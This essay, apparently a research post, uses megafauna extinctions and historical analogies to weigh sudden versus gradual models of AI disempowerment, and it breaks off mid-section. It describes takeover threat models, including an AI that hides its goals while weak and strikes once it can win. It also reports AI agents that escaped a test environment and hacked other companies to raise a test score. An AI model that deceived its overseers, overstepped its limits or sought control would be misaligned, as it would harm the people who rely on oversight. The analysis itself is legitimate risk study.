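Ngo is most confident in the first premise, then the fourth, the third and the second, assuming in each case that the earlier premises are true. Ngo gives no probabilities, but if each premise had an 80% chance of being true given the earlier ones, the chance that all four are true would be 41%.

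Fossils can help us judge how much would follow from the first premise, but not whether it is true. Neanderthals were closer to modern humans in intelligence than mammoths were, yet both disappeared, so the size of the intelligence gap is a poor guide to whether the species already living in a place will survive.

The second premise, about AI goals, is the one in which Ngo has the least confidence, but it may matter less than it seems. Each generation of hunters kept eating, having children and moving into new land, without any plan to empty a continent. Ngo similarly argues that human success depended on a "relentless drive to survive and thrive" as well as on intelligence, and admits that the argument about AI goals may rely too much on treating AIs like people. An AI that answers a question and then stops has no such drive. But the companies and governments that use it do want to grow,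 and could keep expanding its role even if the AI has no large goal of its own.

In 2020 Ngo gave little credence to arguments about harm from structural changes of this kind, because nobody had examined them in depth. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) has since made such an argument at length.

The third premise doesn't require a newcomer to be hostile, because people mostly wanted the animals' meat, land or water. Conflicting goals are most dangerous when both sides need the same things, and machines need land and energy, though not food. The loss of the animals doesn't show whether AI's goals will conflict with ours, because developers can try to train AI to look after people, and hunters had no such training to look after the animals. Ngo expects a conflict by default, because human desires are complex and the tools for shaping an AI's goals are inadequate.

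The animals' history supports the fourth premise more than the others. Bison and some other species have recovered in number, but no large animal has regained control over its own future. But Ngo thinks the outcome with AI also depends on how fast AI develops, how well people can see what it is doing, how tightly they restrict it and how well they cooperate. Mammoths couldn't influence anything comparable, so their extinction can't show how much these safeguards would help.

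### Turning the comparison into a number

In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* (2023), Zach Freitas-Groff tried to quantify the comparison. The method uses reference classes, which are groups of past events that the arrival of superhuman AI might resemble. The share of those events that ended badly gives a base rate, a starting probability to adjust using other evidence. One class was the emergence of a species much more intelligent than those already present.

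Freitas-Groff began with the share of megafauna that died out after humans arrived. But humans are the only intelligent species known to have caused widespread extinctions, so Freitas-Groff also divided the human figures by eight, the number of living great ape species, or by about 450, the number of living primate species, as if each species had been equally likely to cause the extinctions. The reference class also includes mammals that people introduced to islands, which aren't necessarily smarter than the local animals but have abilities that are new there.

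| What the estimate counts | Extinction rate |
|---|---|
| Megafauna genera, after humans arrived | 67% |
| Megafauna species, after humans arrived | 50% |
| All mammal species, projected for the next 100 years | 16% |
| Megafauna species, divided among 8 great apes | 6.3% |
| Megafauna species, divided among 450 primates | 0.11% |
| Island bird species, per predatory mammal introduced | 0.58% |
| Island bird species, per plant-eating mammal introduced | 0% |

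Across the whole class, the estimates for AI's first fifty years ranged from 0 to 67%, with a weighted mean of 6.69%, though another part of the document gives the mean as 8.24%. Freitas-Groff then combined this class with others, such as asteroids, earlier inventions and faulty products, to get a probability of roughly 0.03–4% that AI would cause human extinction by 2070. Freitas-Groff also estimated that AI would control 16–26% of the resources people now have.

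The two ends of the extinction range come from averaging the same figures in different ways. The ordinary average is 3.75%. The geometric average, which multiplies the odds instead of adding the probabilities, is about 0.03%, because one tiny estimate lowers it sharply. For example, the ordinary average of 50% and 0.1% is about 25%, but the geometric average is about 3%. The choice of average could affect how much priority AI safety gets. Ngo warns against making it a major priority if the chance of catastrophe is much less than 1%, partly because such a low figure would suggest that the basic concepts were confused.

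The animal cases contribute little to the 16–26% figure. The species class alone gives a mean of about 6%, while the class based on governments and companies gives 20% and the one based on forecasts of automation gives 31%. The 16–26% figure also isn't an estimate of disempowerment, because AI could control resources on people's behalf.

### Which animals should people compare themselves with?

Dividing by 450 primates makes sense only if AI is no more likely to resemble humans than lemurs. Freitas-Groff cites Carlsmith's point that chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but never controlled what happened to them. This partly supports dividing, since a more intelligent species often doesn't displace the others. But Ngo is worried about AIs that surpass people in technology and organisation, the abilities that set humans apart from other primates. If AI gets that far, the undivided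 figures are more relevant.

The undivided figures also have a problem, because they mostly describe the hardest-hit animals. Across all sizes, 351 mammal species are known to have died out in the last 126,000 years and about 6,500 are still alive, so the known losses are only about 5%. Like the hardest-hit animals, people are heavier than most mammals and breed slowly. But there are more than eight billion people, spread over every habitable region, which should make them much harder to exterminate than ground sloths, though not necessarily harder to disempower.

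One reader suggested that Freitas-Groff base the comparison on extinct human species instead of megafauna, because AI would compete with people for the same roles, much as *Homo sapiens* competed with Neanderthals for food. Freitas-Groff replied with a guess that *Homo sapiens* might have caused the extinction of about one human species out of 18, or 6%, but considered the estimate too uncertain to include.

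The extinction rate could easily be far higher, because many of those 18 species had disappeared before *Homo sapiens* spread across the world. If we count only the species that were still alive then, all of them are gone. If we treat Neanderthals as having merged with modern humans instead of going extinct, the rate falls again. A comment on *Paleontological study of extinctions supports AI as a existential threat to humanity* uses the highest rate, and predicts that people will go extinct like every other upright ape if AI competes with them for the same niche.

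The megafauna figures all describe one newcomer, humans, and none of these choices solves that basic problem. We can learn a lot from hundreds of lost species about which residents are vulnerable to humans, but not about how much newcomers vary.

### Where people differ from mammoths

People build AI and choose what to train it on, which tasks to give it and whether to release it, whereas mammoths had no control over how hunters developed. This difference favours people, and Freitas-Groff cites it as a reason the base rates might be too high. This advantage is smaller if training produces goals that nobody intended. Developers also compete to make AI more capable, so people are strengthening the newcomer themselves.

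*Paleontological study of extinctions* expresses the hope that people can adapt to AI as Africa's animals adapted to humans. Those animals had more than a million years to adapt, but people can change a law or a safety test within months, without waiting for natural selection.

People can also see the danger coming. They can study what happened to other species and agree on limits, which no animal could do. But this helps only if they can act together. A company that slows down may lose customers to one that doesn't, and a country may fear falling behind its rivals. In August 2025, David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto and co-author of *Gradual Disempowerment*, told Robert Wiblin that he expected politicians to promise that AI would never take people's jobs but to have no workable way of slowing automation.

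AI depends on people more than hunters depended on any one kind of animal. It runs on chips, power stations and cables that people make and repair. For now this protects people, since AI systems that wiped them out would soon stop working. But the first Americans apparently relied on very large plant-eaters, and this didn't save those animals, because people could switch to other food. AI's dependence on people would likewise protect them only until it had a substitute, which would mean machines that can build and repair other machines. People are also coming to depend on AI, which makes it harder to switch off.

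People are at a disadvantage because AI can be copied much faster than a human population can grow. A human population growing 1% a year takes about 70 years to double. Developers can copy a trained AI model onto as many suitable computers as they have, and improve all the copies at once. A new model can also start with nearly all of its predecessor's abilities, whereas human skills had to accumulate over generations. Ngo expects copying, learning from one another and self-improvement to be important once AIs reach roughly human level.

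Freitas-Groff tried to allow for this by estimating how much computing human brains had done by the time of the megafauna extinctions, and put the chance that AI will do as much within ten years of reaching superhuman level at about 25%. Freitas-Groff also considered the possibility that AI will change the world no faster than a biological species would, in which case almost nothing would happen in ten years.

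The animals' long declines are a poor basis for predicting how long people would have, and adjusting for AI's faster computation may not fix that. The hunters' pace depended on how fast they could walk, have children and settle new country, so thinking faster would have helped them only so much. AI will also have to wait for factories and power lines, though it can spread through existing computers much sooner.

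### Trade and the aristocrats

A mammoth had nothing to offer hunters except its body, but people can own property, sell their work and make contracts. This is the basis for a more optimistic view of disempowerment. In a comment on Kulveit's post, Matthew Barnett argues that groups often lose relative power as economies grow, but that this needn't make them worse off, because one side's gain isn't always the other's loss. Barnett's example is the aristocracy, which lost influence as a class during the Industrial Revolution. Many aristocrats still profited from industry, and most other people eventually became better off.

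Barnett expects humanity to lose power but doesn't think this would necessarily be bad, partly because AIs may deserve moral consideration too. The argument is therefore about how well people would live, and it gives little reason to expect that they would stay in charge.

*Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (2024) uses the same aristocrats as a warning. Before the Industrial Revolution, they controlled politics and owned most of the land, which was the main form of wealth. They should have been in a perfect position to own the factories and railways too, yet within 100 to 200 years they had become minor or irrelevant.

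The essay gives several reasons why landowners fell behind industrialists. One is that new kinds of capital grew much faster than land. Suppose a landowner starts with 100 times as much money as an industrialist, but the landowner's fortune grows by 1% a year and the industrialist's by 6%. The industrialist will catch up in about 95 years, even though the landowner will by then be more than two and a half times as rich as at the start. Investing in industry wouldn't necessarily have kept the landowner ahead, because most of the growth came from new firms, some of which needed little outside money. Owners also can't capture all the gains from something whose value they don't understand. If a landlord rents a shed for £100 to an inventor who would have paid £10,000, the inventor keeps the difference.

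One reader replied that the parallel fails if people learn to make AIs reliably loyal. The situation would then be like an industrial revolution in which many industrialists and workers were devoted to making the aristocrats richer.

Duvenaud believes the English aristocrats ended up slightly poorer in absolute terms. The evidence fits Barnett's view better. *A reconsideration of the economic decline of the British aristocracy 1858–2018* (Bond and Morton, 2024) examines records of the wealth that hereditary peers left when they died. That wealth began to fall only after the First World War, well over a century after industrialisation began, and the fall was not linked to farmland prices. Other rich people were losing their share of the country's wealth at the same time. The Conversation's *The British aristocracy* reports that peers' average wealth fell from a high of more than £20 million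 in today's money to about £5 million. The records of wealth at death leave out land tied up in family settlements, so they may miss some earlier losses.

The peers had already lost much of their power by the time their wealth began to fall. In 1911 Parliament took away the House of Lords' right to veto most laws. The British case therefore supports Barnett's claim that a group can lose control and still live well. But it is an unusually gentle case. The French monarchy and China's Qing dynasty fell in revolutions, and people tend to draw their examples from the royal and noble families that survived.

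### Living well while others need you

The aristocrats also had the same bodily needs as the workers around them, so an economy that produced food, housing and medicine for workers could supply aristocrats too. An economy run by and for machines might produce very little of what people need.

Duvenaud's main reply to the optimists is that Western states have treated ordinary citizens well for the last 200 or 300 years because they needed them. In his view, freedom and private property were the best way to produce growth, and educated citizens made better workers and soldiers. "Life can only get so bad when you're needed," he told 80,000 Hours. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* credits Kulveit and colleagues with a similar point about culture. Ways of life that left people unproductive tended not to last, they argue, and AI could remove that check.

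Trade alone doesn't solve this problem. If a machine can do a day's work for £1, a person can't charge more than £1 for the same work. An employer might still gain by hiring the person, but £1 may not buy a day's food. Barnett answers that people could live off what they own, as retired people do, and that the law could protect them, just as it already protects each of us from the rest of society, which is much stronger than any one person.

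That protection depends on who makes and enforces the law. Retired people can vote, and the workers who support them expect to retire one day. AIs would have no such reason to keep supporting humans. One critic asked Barnett whether chimpanzees could have passed a law to keep humans out of their forests.

Duvenaud thinks people might keep their property and collect a small income from the machine economy forever. He expects AI to make life better at first, perhaps for a long time. He worries about what happens after the machine economy has doubled so often that land or energy becomes scarce. He imagines a family living in luxury on an acre of land, and a government that comes to see this as a criminal waste of space and energy that could support millions of digital minds.

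### Dogs, cattle and horses

Some animals have done extremely well, at least in numbers, by being useful to people. *The global biomass of mammals since 1850* (2025) estimates that in the 1850s wild mammals weighed about 200 million tonnes, roughly as much as people and their domestic mammals combined. People and domestic mammals now weigh about 1,100 million tonnes. Wild mammals now weigh about 60 million tonnes, according to the Weizmann Institute, two-thirds of it in the sea.

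Cattle weigh about 420 million tonnes, slightly more than all the people on Earth and 21 times as much as all wild land mammals. The Weizmann Institute also reports that domestic dogs alone weigh as much as all wild land mammals. Their wild relatives have fared much worse. The aurochs, the wild ancestor of cattle, is extinct, and there are only a few hundred thousand wolves, compared with hundreds of millions of dogs.

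Cattle are among the most numerous large animals that have ever lived, but farmers decide what they eat, which of them breed and when they die. Freitas-Groff's measure of the resources that humans control includes domestic animals such as cattle.

*Paleontological study of extinctions* offers dogs as a hopeful model, because dogs and people benefit each other. Many dogs live longer and more comfortably than wolves do. But people choose most pedigree dogs' mates, and have bred some dogs to have faces so flat that they struggle to breathe. If AI treated people as kindly as most owners treat their dogs, people might be safe and comfortable, but they would still have lost control over their future.

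Even animals that are secure because people find them useful can lose that security when people no longer need them. The United States had more than 20 million horses and mules around 1915 and about 3 million by 1960. The animals could still pull ploughs and carts as well as before, but farmers had bought tractors.

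## Does the record favour sudden or gradual models of AI disempowerment?

American farmers gave up most of their horses and mules over about 45 years, which is within one farmer's lifetime but spans four or five generations of horses. Nobody attacked the horses, and no single event made them useless. People who expect AI to disempower humanity disagree about whether it would happen gradually, as it did to the horses, or in one short episode.

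### Sudden takeover

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) calls the sudden model the "decisive" hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, superintelligent AI, meaning AI far more capable than people, could cause an abrupt catastrophe that kills everyone or leaves humanity unable to recover. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares made this case to a wide audience in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

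The usual argument starts from the idea that intelligence and goals are independent, so a very capable AI could want almost anything. Whatever it wants will be easier to get if it has more resources and nobody can switch it off. In an example that Nick Bostrom made famous, an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips kills people to stop them interfering, and then turns their bodies into paperclips. Such an AI would have reason to behave well while it was weak, and to act only once it expected to win.

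This explains why an AI might take over, but not why it would happen soon or quickly. People expect speed mostly because they think AI will do AI research, so each improvement will bring the next one sooner. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. A company would rather rely on such AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers in the world without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will be able to do all white-collar work before 2028.

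The extinctions share some features with the sudden model. People brought abilities that the animals had never encountered, they didn't need to hate the animals to wipe them out, and the losses were permanent. In a few places the animals also died out quickly, as the moa did in New Zealand.

No group of hunters planned to take over a continent, waited until it was strong enough and then struck. Even the moa died in many separate hunts. This is only weak evidence against a sudden AI takeover, because scattered bands of hunters had no way to agree on a plan, while copies of one AI could share one in seconds.

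### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could lose control even if AI never makes a sudden leap in ability and never tries to seize power. At present, people influence the economy, culture and the state openly, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. They also have influence because they are needed, since a country that lets its workers and soldiers starve will soon be poor and defenceless. This second kind of influence is easy to overlook because every society so far has had it.

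Wages have made up about 60% of US output for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70%, so people do most of the work and decide most of what gets made. If AI can do the work more cheaply, firms that insist on human staff and human checks will lose business to firms that don't. Workers and employers who expect this will stop investing in human skills, which will make AI even more attractive. People might stay rich for a long time through investments or state payments while their share of economic decisions shrinks. In the worse version, businesses run by AI bid up the price of land and energy until people can't afford to live.

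Culture could change in a similar way once machines make, spread and choose much of what people read and watch. Kulveit and colleagues give an early example. In 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes adopted an erratic persona named Sydney. Users posted so many of these conversations that Sydney entered the training data of later models, and a few lines of prompting could bring it out in other companies' systems. Sydney did little harm, but it shows that a pattern of behaviour can spread partly because machines reproduce it easily.

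States need citizens to pay taxes, staff offices and serve in the army. Governments that rely on oil revenue have less need to listen to their citizens, and Kulveit and colleagues expect the same of governments that rely on taxes from AI companies. Human soldiers can also refuse to fire on a crowd. AI police would not refuse unless someone designed them to, and AI surveillance might let governments stop a protest before it began.

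A remedy in the economy can leave people weaker in politics or culture, and the reverse. Suppose a government taxes AI companies and pays an income to everyone who has lost a job. People can then buy food, but they now rely on a state that no longer depends on them. If the government also regulates AI-made media to protect its citizens, it gains more power over what they believe. Meanwhile, the companies can spend their growing profits on lobbying and advertising.

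The extinctions resemble gradual models of AI disempowerment in that nobody had to intend them. Hunters were feeding their families and farmers were clearing fields. In places such as Madagascar, several pressures made one another worse. Neanderthals may also have disappeared without a decisive battle.

The mechanism is different, though, because hunters never needed mammoths to run their camps, so the mammoths couldn't lose influence by becoming unnecessary. The American horses lost their security that way, so they fit this model better than any extinct animal does. People might also benefit from AI for years while losing control to it, whereas the mammoths gained nothing from the hunters.

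### Small harms and a final shock

Kasirzadeh's alternative to sudden takeover is the "accumulative" hypothesis, in which many smaller AI harms weaken society until a further event makes it collapse permanently. Kasirzadeh describes a world in 2040 where fake videos and personalised propaganda have made public debate almost impossible. Networks of hijacked household devices attack power grids, small laboratories use AI to design pathogens, and governments watch everyone. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025.

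Society could probably survive any one of these problems. Together they make each new one harder to handle, because a government that nobody trusts will struggle to manage a blackout or an epidemic. Kasirzadeh compares the way trouble spreads to one power station's failure moving through a grid, and the final collapse to a glass shattering under increasing pressure. Society might partly recover several times before that collapse.

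Kasirzadeh's account and that of Kulveit and colleagues are both gradual, but they make different predictions. In Kasirzadeh's account the economy and the state break down, whereas Kulveit and colleagues describe how they may work extremely well by the usual measures but stop serving people.

Several extinctions look like a slow weakening followed by a shock. At Rancho La Brea, plant-eaters had been declining for about 900 years before large fires began. The mammoths of St Paul Island survived for thousands of years after the sea cut them off, until their shrinking island ran short of fresh water.

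The parallel is weaker for the newcomers' own fate. People could live without mammoths, so they did well as the mammoths disappeared. AI still needs power grids and repair crews, so a collapse of civilisation would probably ruin AI systems too.

### How long is abrupt?

Whether a decline counts as abrupt depends on what its length is compared with. Comparing it with a human lifetime shows whether one person could have seen the change happen, while comparing it with the declining species' generation time shows how much chance the species had to adapt by natural selection. The table uses 70 years for a human lifetime, 25 years for a human generation, 10 years for a horse generation and 10 to 25 years for a generation of other large animals.

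The table's last row is a forecast by the AI researcher Andrew Critch, which Kulveit and colleagues quote. He sees a 50% chance that people will gradually hand control of the Earth to AI in a way that leads to human extinction. He thinks the handover would most likely happen between 2030 and 2040, and that the last people would die between 2040 and 2050.

| Decline | Length | Human lifetimes | Generations of those in decline |
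|---|---|---|---|
| New Zealand's moa | About 210 years | 3 | 8–21 |
| North America's large mammals | 2,600–18,000 years | 37–257 | 100–1,800 |
| American horses and mules | About 45 years | 0.6 | 4–5 |
| People, in Critch's forecast | Up to 20 years | Up to 0.3 | Less than 1 |

The moa died out quickly by evolutionary standards, but their extinction still took longer than a human lifetime. Critch's forecast is a gradual model, yet the process it describes would be at least ten times as fast. People who argue over "sudden" and "gradual" AI scenarios may therefore be disagreeing about whether disempowerment would take months or decades, both of which are very short compared with anything in the table's second row.

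For preventing a decline, the most useful comparison is between how long it takes to become irreversible and how long the incumbents need to respond. They have to notice the problem, agree on what to do and do it in that time. Mammoths couldn't count their herds or limit hunting, so even 10,000 years was too short for them. Twenty years could be long enough for people, but if they recognised the danger only in year 18, they would have no more time to act than in a two-year crisis.

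Governments often need longer than that. Amodei (2026) complains in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that Congress can take several years to act. He runs Anthropic, a leading AI company, and notes that in only four years AI went from barely writing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at such companies.

Slow pressure can also end in fast collapse. In the mammoth simulation, hunters killed a fixed number of animals each year, slightly more than the herd could replace. The population looked almost stable for three centuries and then vanished within a lifetime. Kulveit and colleagues describe a simplified economic model in which AI steadily takes over tasks until none are left for people. Wages rise at first because cheap machines make the remaining human work more valuable, but they collapse before the last task is automated. In 2019, the AI researcher Paul Christiano made a related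 prediction of a slow catastrophe in which systems that seek influence eventually cause sudden breakdowns.

An AI could also gain a decisive advantage in a week, and people could live on under it for centuries before dying out. Whether the catastrophe counted as sudden would then depend on whether it was dated by the end of human control or the end of humanity.

### Faster progress at Anthropic

The best recent evidence on speed comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Its staff spent 11 weeks studying internal data at Anthropic and interviewed about 15 employees. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. Lifland and colleagues report that METR would not be surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times, and that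 it guesses help from AI accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up.

Cotra, who wrote *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), works at METR but played no part in the assessment. AI improves partly because companies use more computing power and partly because researchers find better methods. Suppose each normally contributes half, and computing power keeps growing at its old rate. To double the pace of progress, AI would have to help researchers find better methods three times as fast, since 1 + 3 is twice 1 + 1.

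Finding those methods takes computing power for experiments as well as researchers' work. If the two matter equally, progress on methods rises with the square root of the work, so tripling progress takes nine times as much work. Cotra estimates that to double progress, researchers at first had to work 4 to 9 times as fast, and now perhaps 10 times as fast, because they have already made the easier discoveries. Anthropic's staff put their own speed-up at about 12 times.

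Cotra warns that the gains could compound, and that a simple extrapolation would give superintelligence within a year. But if each discovery is harder than the last, AI's help has to keep growing just to hold progress at its new speed. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, takes the report as a sign that AI may be improving itself with little human help in less than a year, partly because METR saw no clear bottleneck. Readers can't check METR's judgment, because Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks.

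The estimate is also uncertain. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found a separate speed-up that began around 2024, but notes that it may be smaller for tasks whose answers are hard to check. Running a country or a company involves many such tasks.

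Even so, the figure matters for response time. If Congress took three years to pass a law, AI progressing at twice the old rate would make what used to be six years' worth of progress. At 1.3 times the old rate it would make about four years' worth, and at 3 times, nine. People may also be slow to notice that progress has sped up. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the company's July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

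METR measured how fast AI is improving, which does not show how fast people are losing power. Its estimate supports the sudden model's expectation of rapid progress, but is not evidence that an AI would try to take over. Faster progress would also speed up gradual disempowerment, though firms, courts and voters would still take time to hand over their decisions.

### Would people resist?

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that the gradual models omit conflict. In both Kulveit's account and Kasirzadeh's, feedback only makes matters worse, and people mostly watch. Societies have often fought over disruptive machines. The Luddites, English textile workers, broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers broke threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the 1830s. Hollywood's writers went on strike in 2023 partly to demand rules on AI. Many workers threatened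 by AI are highly skilled, which may make them better at organising.

Jedlička uses the term "social singularity" for the point when people's reaction to the AI they expect becomes strong enough to redirect AI development, possibly before the technology reaches any threshold. Predictions of AI takeover could frighten people into preventing it, whereas a prediction that a bank will fail can come true because customers believe it and withdraw their money. Countries would also react differently from one another, so Jedlička doubts that disempowerment would be as global and uniform as Kulveit and colleagues suppose.

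The fossil record can't directly test whether organised resistance would work, because mammoths couldn't organise. Simpler defences, such as faster breeding in thinned herds and a learned wariness of people, often failed to save large animals, partly because hunters could live on other food. Human protest could fail similarly if it temporarily slowed the spread of AI but left companies and states with the same reasons to adopt it. Jedlička concedes that the direct effects of machine-breaking were often short-lived.

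The objection is also a little unfair to Kulveit and colleagues, who do ask whether people would notice and organise. They answer that companies would use their wealth to shape laws and opinion, and that AI surveillance could suppress unrest. That is convincing for a late stage, when the state no longer needs its people, but much less so now, while workers can still stop an economy by refusing to work. Kulveit and colleagues' account therefore implies that resistance has its best chance early, when most people still have little reason to resist.

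Conflict could also end a gradual process abruptly. Jedlička accepts that events might follow the gradual models for years until a revolt interrupts them, and that a failed revolt could strengthen those in power. AI could still take over in either case.

### The calls to slow down

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped from a locked test environment and hacked into at least two other companies to get a better score on a cybersecurity test. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused its model training in response.

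A week later, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. Nolan (2026) reported the first signatures in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, and Willison (2026) put the total at 1,324 a few days later, including Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. The signatories ask the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for slowing AI development. Mowshowitz notes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that they don't ask anyone to slow down yet.

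In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) went further and called for AI capabilities to improve more slowly, so that work on the risks could keep up. Elon Musk and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, reacted favourably. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) agrees that the race is dangerous but objects to letting its current leader set the pace. Lifland and colleagues want an industry-wide pause, followed by an international agreement.

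In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposed principles for legislation in November and listed voluntary steps Anthropic had taken towards them. In *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, Terry (2026) describes the reception outside Anthropic as chilly.

No animal could have done any of this. It is evidence against models in which people drift passively into disempowerment, but much weaker evidence that people will avoid disempowerment. Axios describes the companies as caught in a prisoner's dilemma, in which all of them might prefer a general slowdown but each gains by carrying on, whatever the others do. About four months passed between OpenAI's disclosure and Amodei's proposals for a law. At METR's doubled pace, that is equivalent to eight months of progress at the old rate, and the proposals still have to get through Congress.

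### Which model fits better?

The extinctions fit gradual models somewhat better than sudden takeover. On the continents, people and large animals usually shared the land for thousands of years, and the losses came from ordinary activities that nobody intended to cause them. The extinctions most closely match Kasirzadeh's pattern of a long weakening followed by a quick end. The fossils give less support to the mechanism Kulveit and colleagues describe, because it depends on residents losing their usefulness.

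The extinction record is weak evidence against a sudden takeover by AI. The sudden model assumes an AI that improves itself within months and acts on a plan. Human hunters did neither, so the record would look much the same whether or not that model is right. AI also lacks the limits that slowed the hunters' spread. The regions aren't independent tests either, because the newcomer was human in every one.

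The extinction record should move someone who began evenly split between the two models only slightly towards the gradual one, and direct evidence about AI, such as METR's, should count for more. The extinctions are better evidence that disempowerment doesn't require a takeover, since many species were displaced and then died out without a single decisive defeat by people.

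## What early signs should people look for?

If people can lose control without a takeover, they can't rely on one alarming event to warn them. They would need leading signs, which appear while people can still change the outcome, rather than lagging signs, which appear only afterwards. The large animals left both kinds, and nearly all are easy to misread.

### Earlier maturity

The best candidate for an early sign comes from mastodon tusks, which grew in layers like tree rings. Daniel Fisher, a palaeontologist at the University of Michigan, examined tusks from eight mastodons and found that growth in young males dropped sharply at some age between 10 and 13. Fisher thinks this was when they became sexually mature and had to leave the herd, as young male elephants do today. Discover's *Tusk Tales* reports that this age fell from about 13 to 10 over 2,000 years, while Svenning and colleagues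 date the change to the last 1,000 years before mastodons died out.

Hunger delays maturity, to the age of 20 or 22 in some living elephants. Hunting can bring it forward in two ways. *Otolith “spawning zones” across multiple Atlantic cod populations* describes both in heavily fished cod. The survivors have more food, so they grow faster. Over generations, animals that mature early also leave more offspring, because many that mature late die before they can breed. The two effects are hard to tell apart.

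An observer at the time could easily have taken this sign for good news, since animals that are well fed, grow fast and breed young look healthy. Fisher has found the same pattern in mammoths, which calved frequently towards the end of the ice age. But Knowable Magazine reports that Fisher had studied only several dozen tusks and wanted ten times as much data. It also reports that most other scientists thought climate mattered more. *Reproductive Life Histories of Mammoths* found that the age of maturity fell only slightly among ten Siberian mammoths.

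Earlier maturity can also continue after the pressure has eased. *Centurial Variation in Size at Maturity of Eastern Baltic Cod* reports that the length at which half the cod are mature fell from 40 cm in the mid-1990s to about 20 cm by the early 2020s. It kept falling after fishing had almost stopped, so someone watching only this sign would have concluded that fishing pressure was increasing.

Rapid changes in maturity came before the collapse of northern cod off Newfoundland. *Intense Habitat-Specific Fisheries-Induced Selection at the Molecular Pan I Locus* found hints of similar changes in Icelandic cod, and its full title says that a major cod fishery faced "imminent collapse". But Iceland cut its catches, and the stock grew. The alarm may have been false, or Iceland may have acted in time.

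### Smaller bodies

Shrinking bodies may give an earlier warning than falling numbers. *Including trait-based early warning signals helps predict population collapse* gives the example of a species in which larger animals have more young. If food runs short, the animals get smaller, then have fewer young, and the population collapses only later.

Whaling records seem to show early signs of a coming collapse. Clements, Blanchard and colleagues (2017), in *Body size shifts and early warning signals precede the historic collapse of whale stocks*, found that the average length of caught whales fell by up to 4 metres over 70 years. They also detected warning signals up to 40 years before whale stocks collapsed worldwide.

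*Whaling catch data are not reliable for analyzing body size shifts* (Clapham and Ivashchenko, 2018) objects that many of the reported lengths were false. Soviet and Japanese whalers misreported the lengths of sperm whales to hide illegal catches of animals shorter than 11.6 metres. Whalers also moved from the Antarctic ice edge, where they had caught mostly large males, to waters with smaller females and young. In the early 1960s they switched from ordinary blue whales to a smaller subspecies. For Antarctic blue whales, the reported drop in length came only after the population had fallen to 1% of its former size, so it was not an early sign of decline.

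Clapham and Ivashchenko agree that reliable records of whale lengths could reveal overhunting. But the people who recorded the lengths had a reason to hide what they were doing. There is a similar risk when AI companies measure the effects of their own products.

Warming can also shrink animals, which is the main difficulty in interpreting size changes among the extinct species. *Investigating the reliability of metapodials as taxonomic Indicators for Beringian horses* describes Alaskan horses that became about 15% smaller as the climate warmed, before they died out. But many surviving species shrank too, so shrinking was a poor guide to which species would disappear. American bison were on average 37% larger in the late ice age than they are now, and jaguars, brown bears and kangaroos have also become smaller.

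### Shrinking range and falling numbers

Mastodons were still widespread just before they disappeared, so their range gave no obvious warning. Chris Widga and colleagues studied mammoth and mastodon remains from 281 places between the Ozarks and Ontario. Scientific American's *Trundling toward Extinction* reports that mastodons were widespread and apparently numerous in their last period, between 14,600 and 12,800 years ago. Widga's team suggests that large predators had become rare, so mastodons multiplied until food limited their numbers and then became vulnerable to droughts and disease.

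Dung-fungus spores from Indiana and New York, however, indicate that large plant-eaters began to decline there about 14,800 years ago and were gone locally by about 13,000 years ago, according to Scientific American's *Tool Found in Mastodon Fossil Supports Role of Human Hunters*. Both findings could be right, because the spores reflect all large plant-eaters together, and mastodons may have done well for a time while other species declined.

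Ranges also shift for harmless reasons. In the Midwest, mammoths did better in cold, dry periods and mastodons in warmer, wetter ones, so either could retreat for centuries and later return. A species can also look stable after losing nearly all its range, as the mammoths on Wrangel Island did for about 6,000 years.

Falling numbers are the most direct sign, but they don't show the cause. *Population reconstructions for humans and megafauna suggest mixed causes* (Broughton and Weitzel, 2018) compared changes in human and animal numbers in North America. It linked three of the extinctions to hunting and found that five others were consistent with the effects of climate change. Declines also don't always end in extinction. Bergman and colleagues found them in over 90% of the surviving species they studied.

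| Sign | Leading or lagging? | How people could misread it |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier maturity | Probably leading | It can look like good health, or outlast its cause |
| Smaller bodies | Sometimes leading | A warmer climate also shrinks animals that survive |
| Smaller range | Either | Animals normally move when the climate changes |
| Falling numbers | Leading only if someone notices early | Counts are noisy, and many declining species survive |
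| Final disappearance | Lagging | The last known animal is rarely the last one alive |

### Slower recovery

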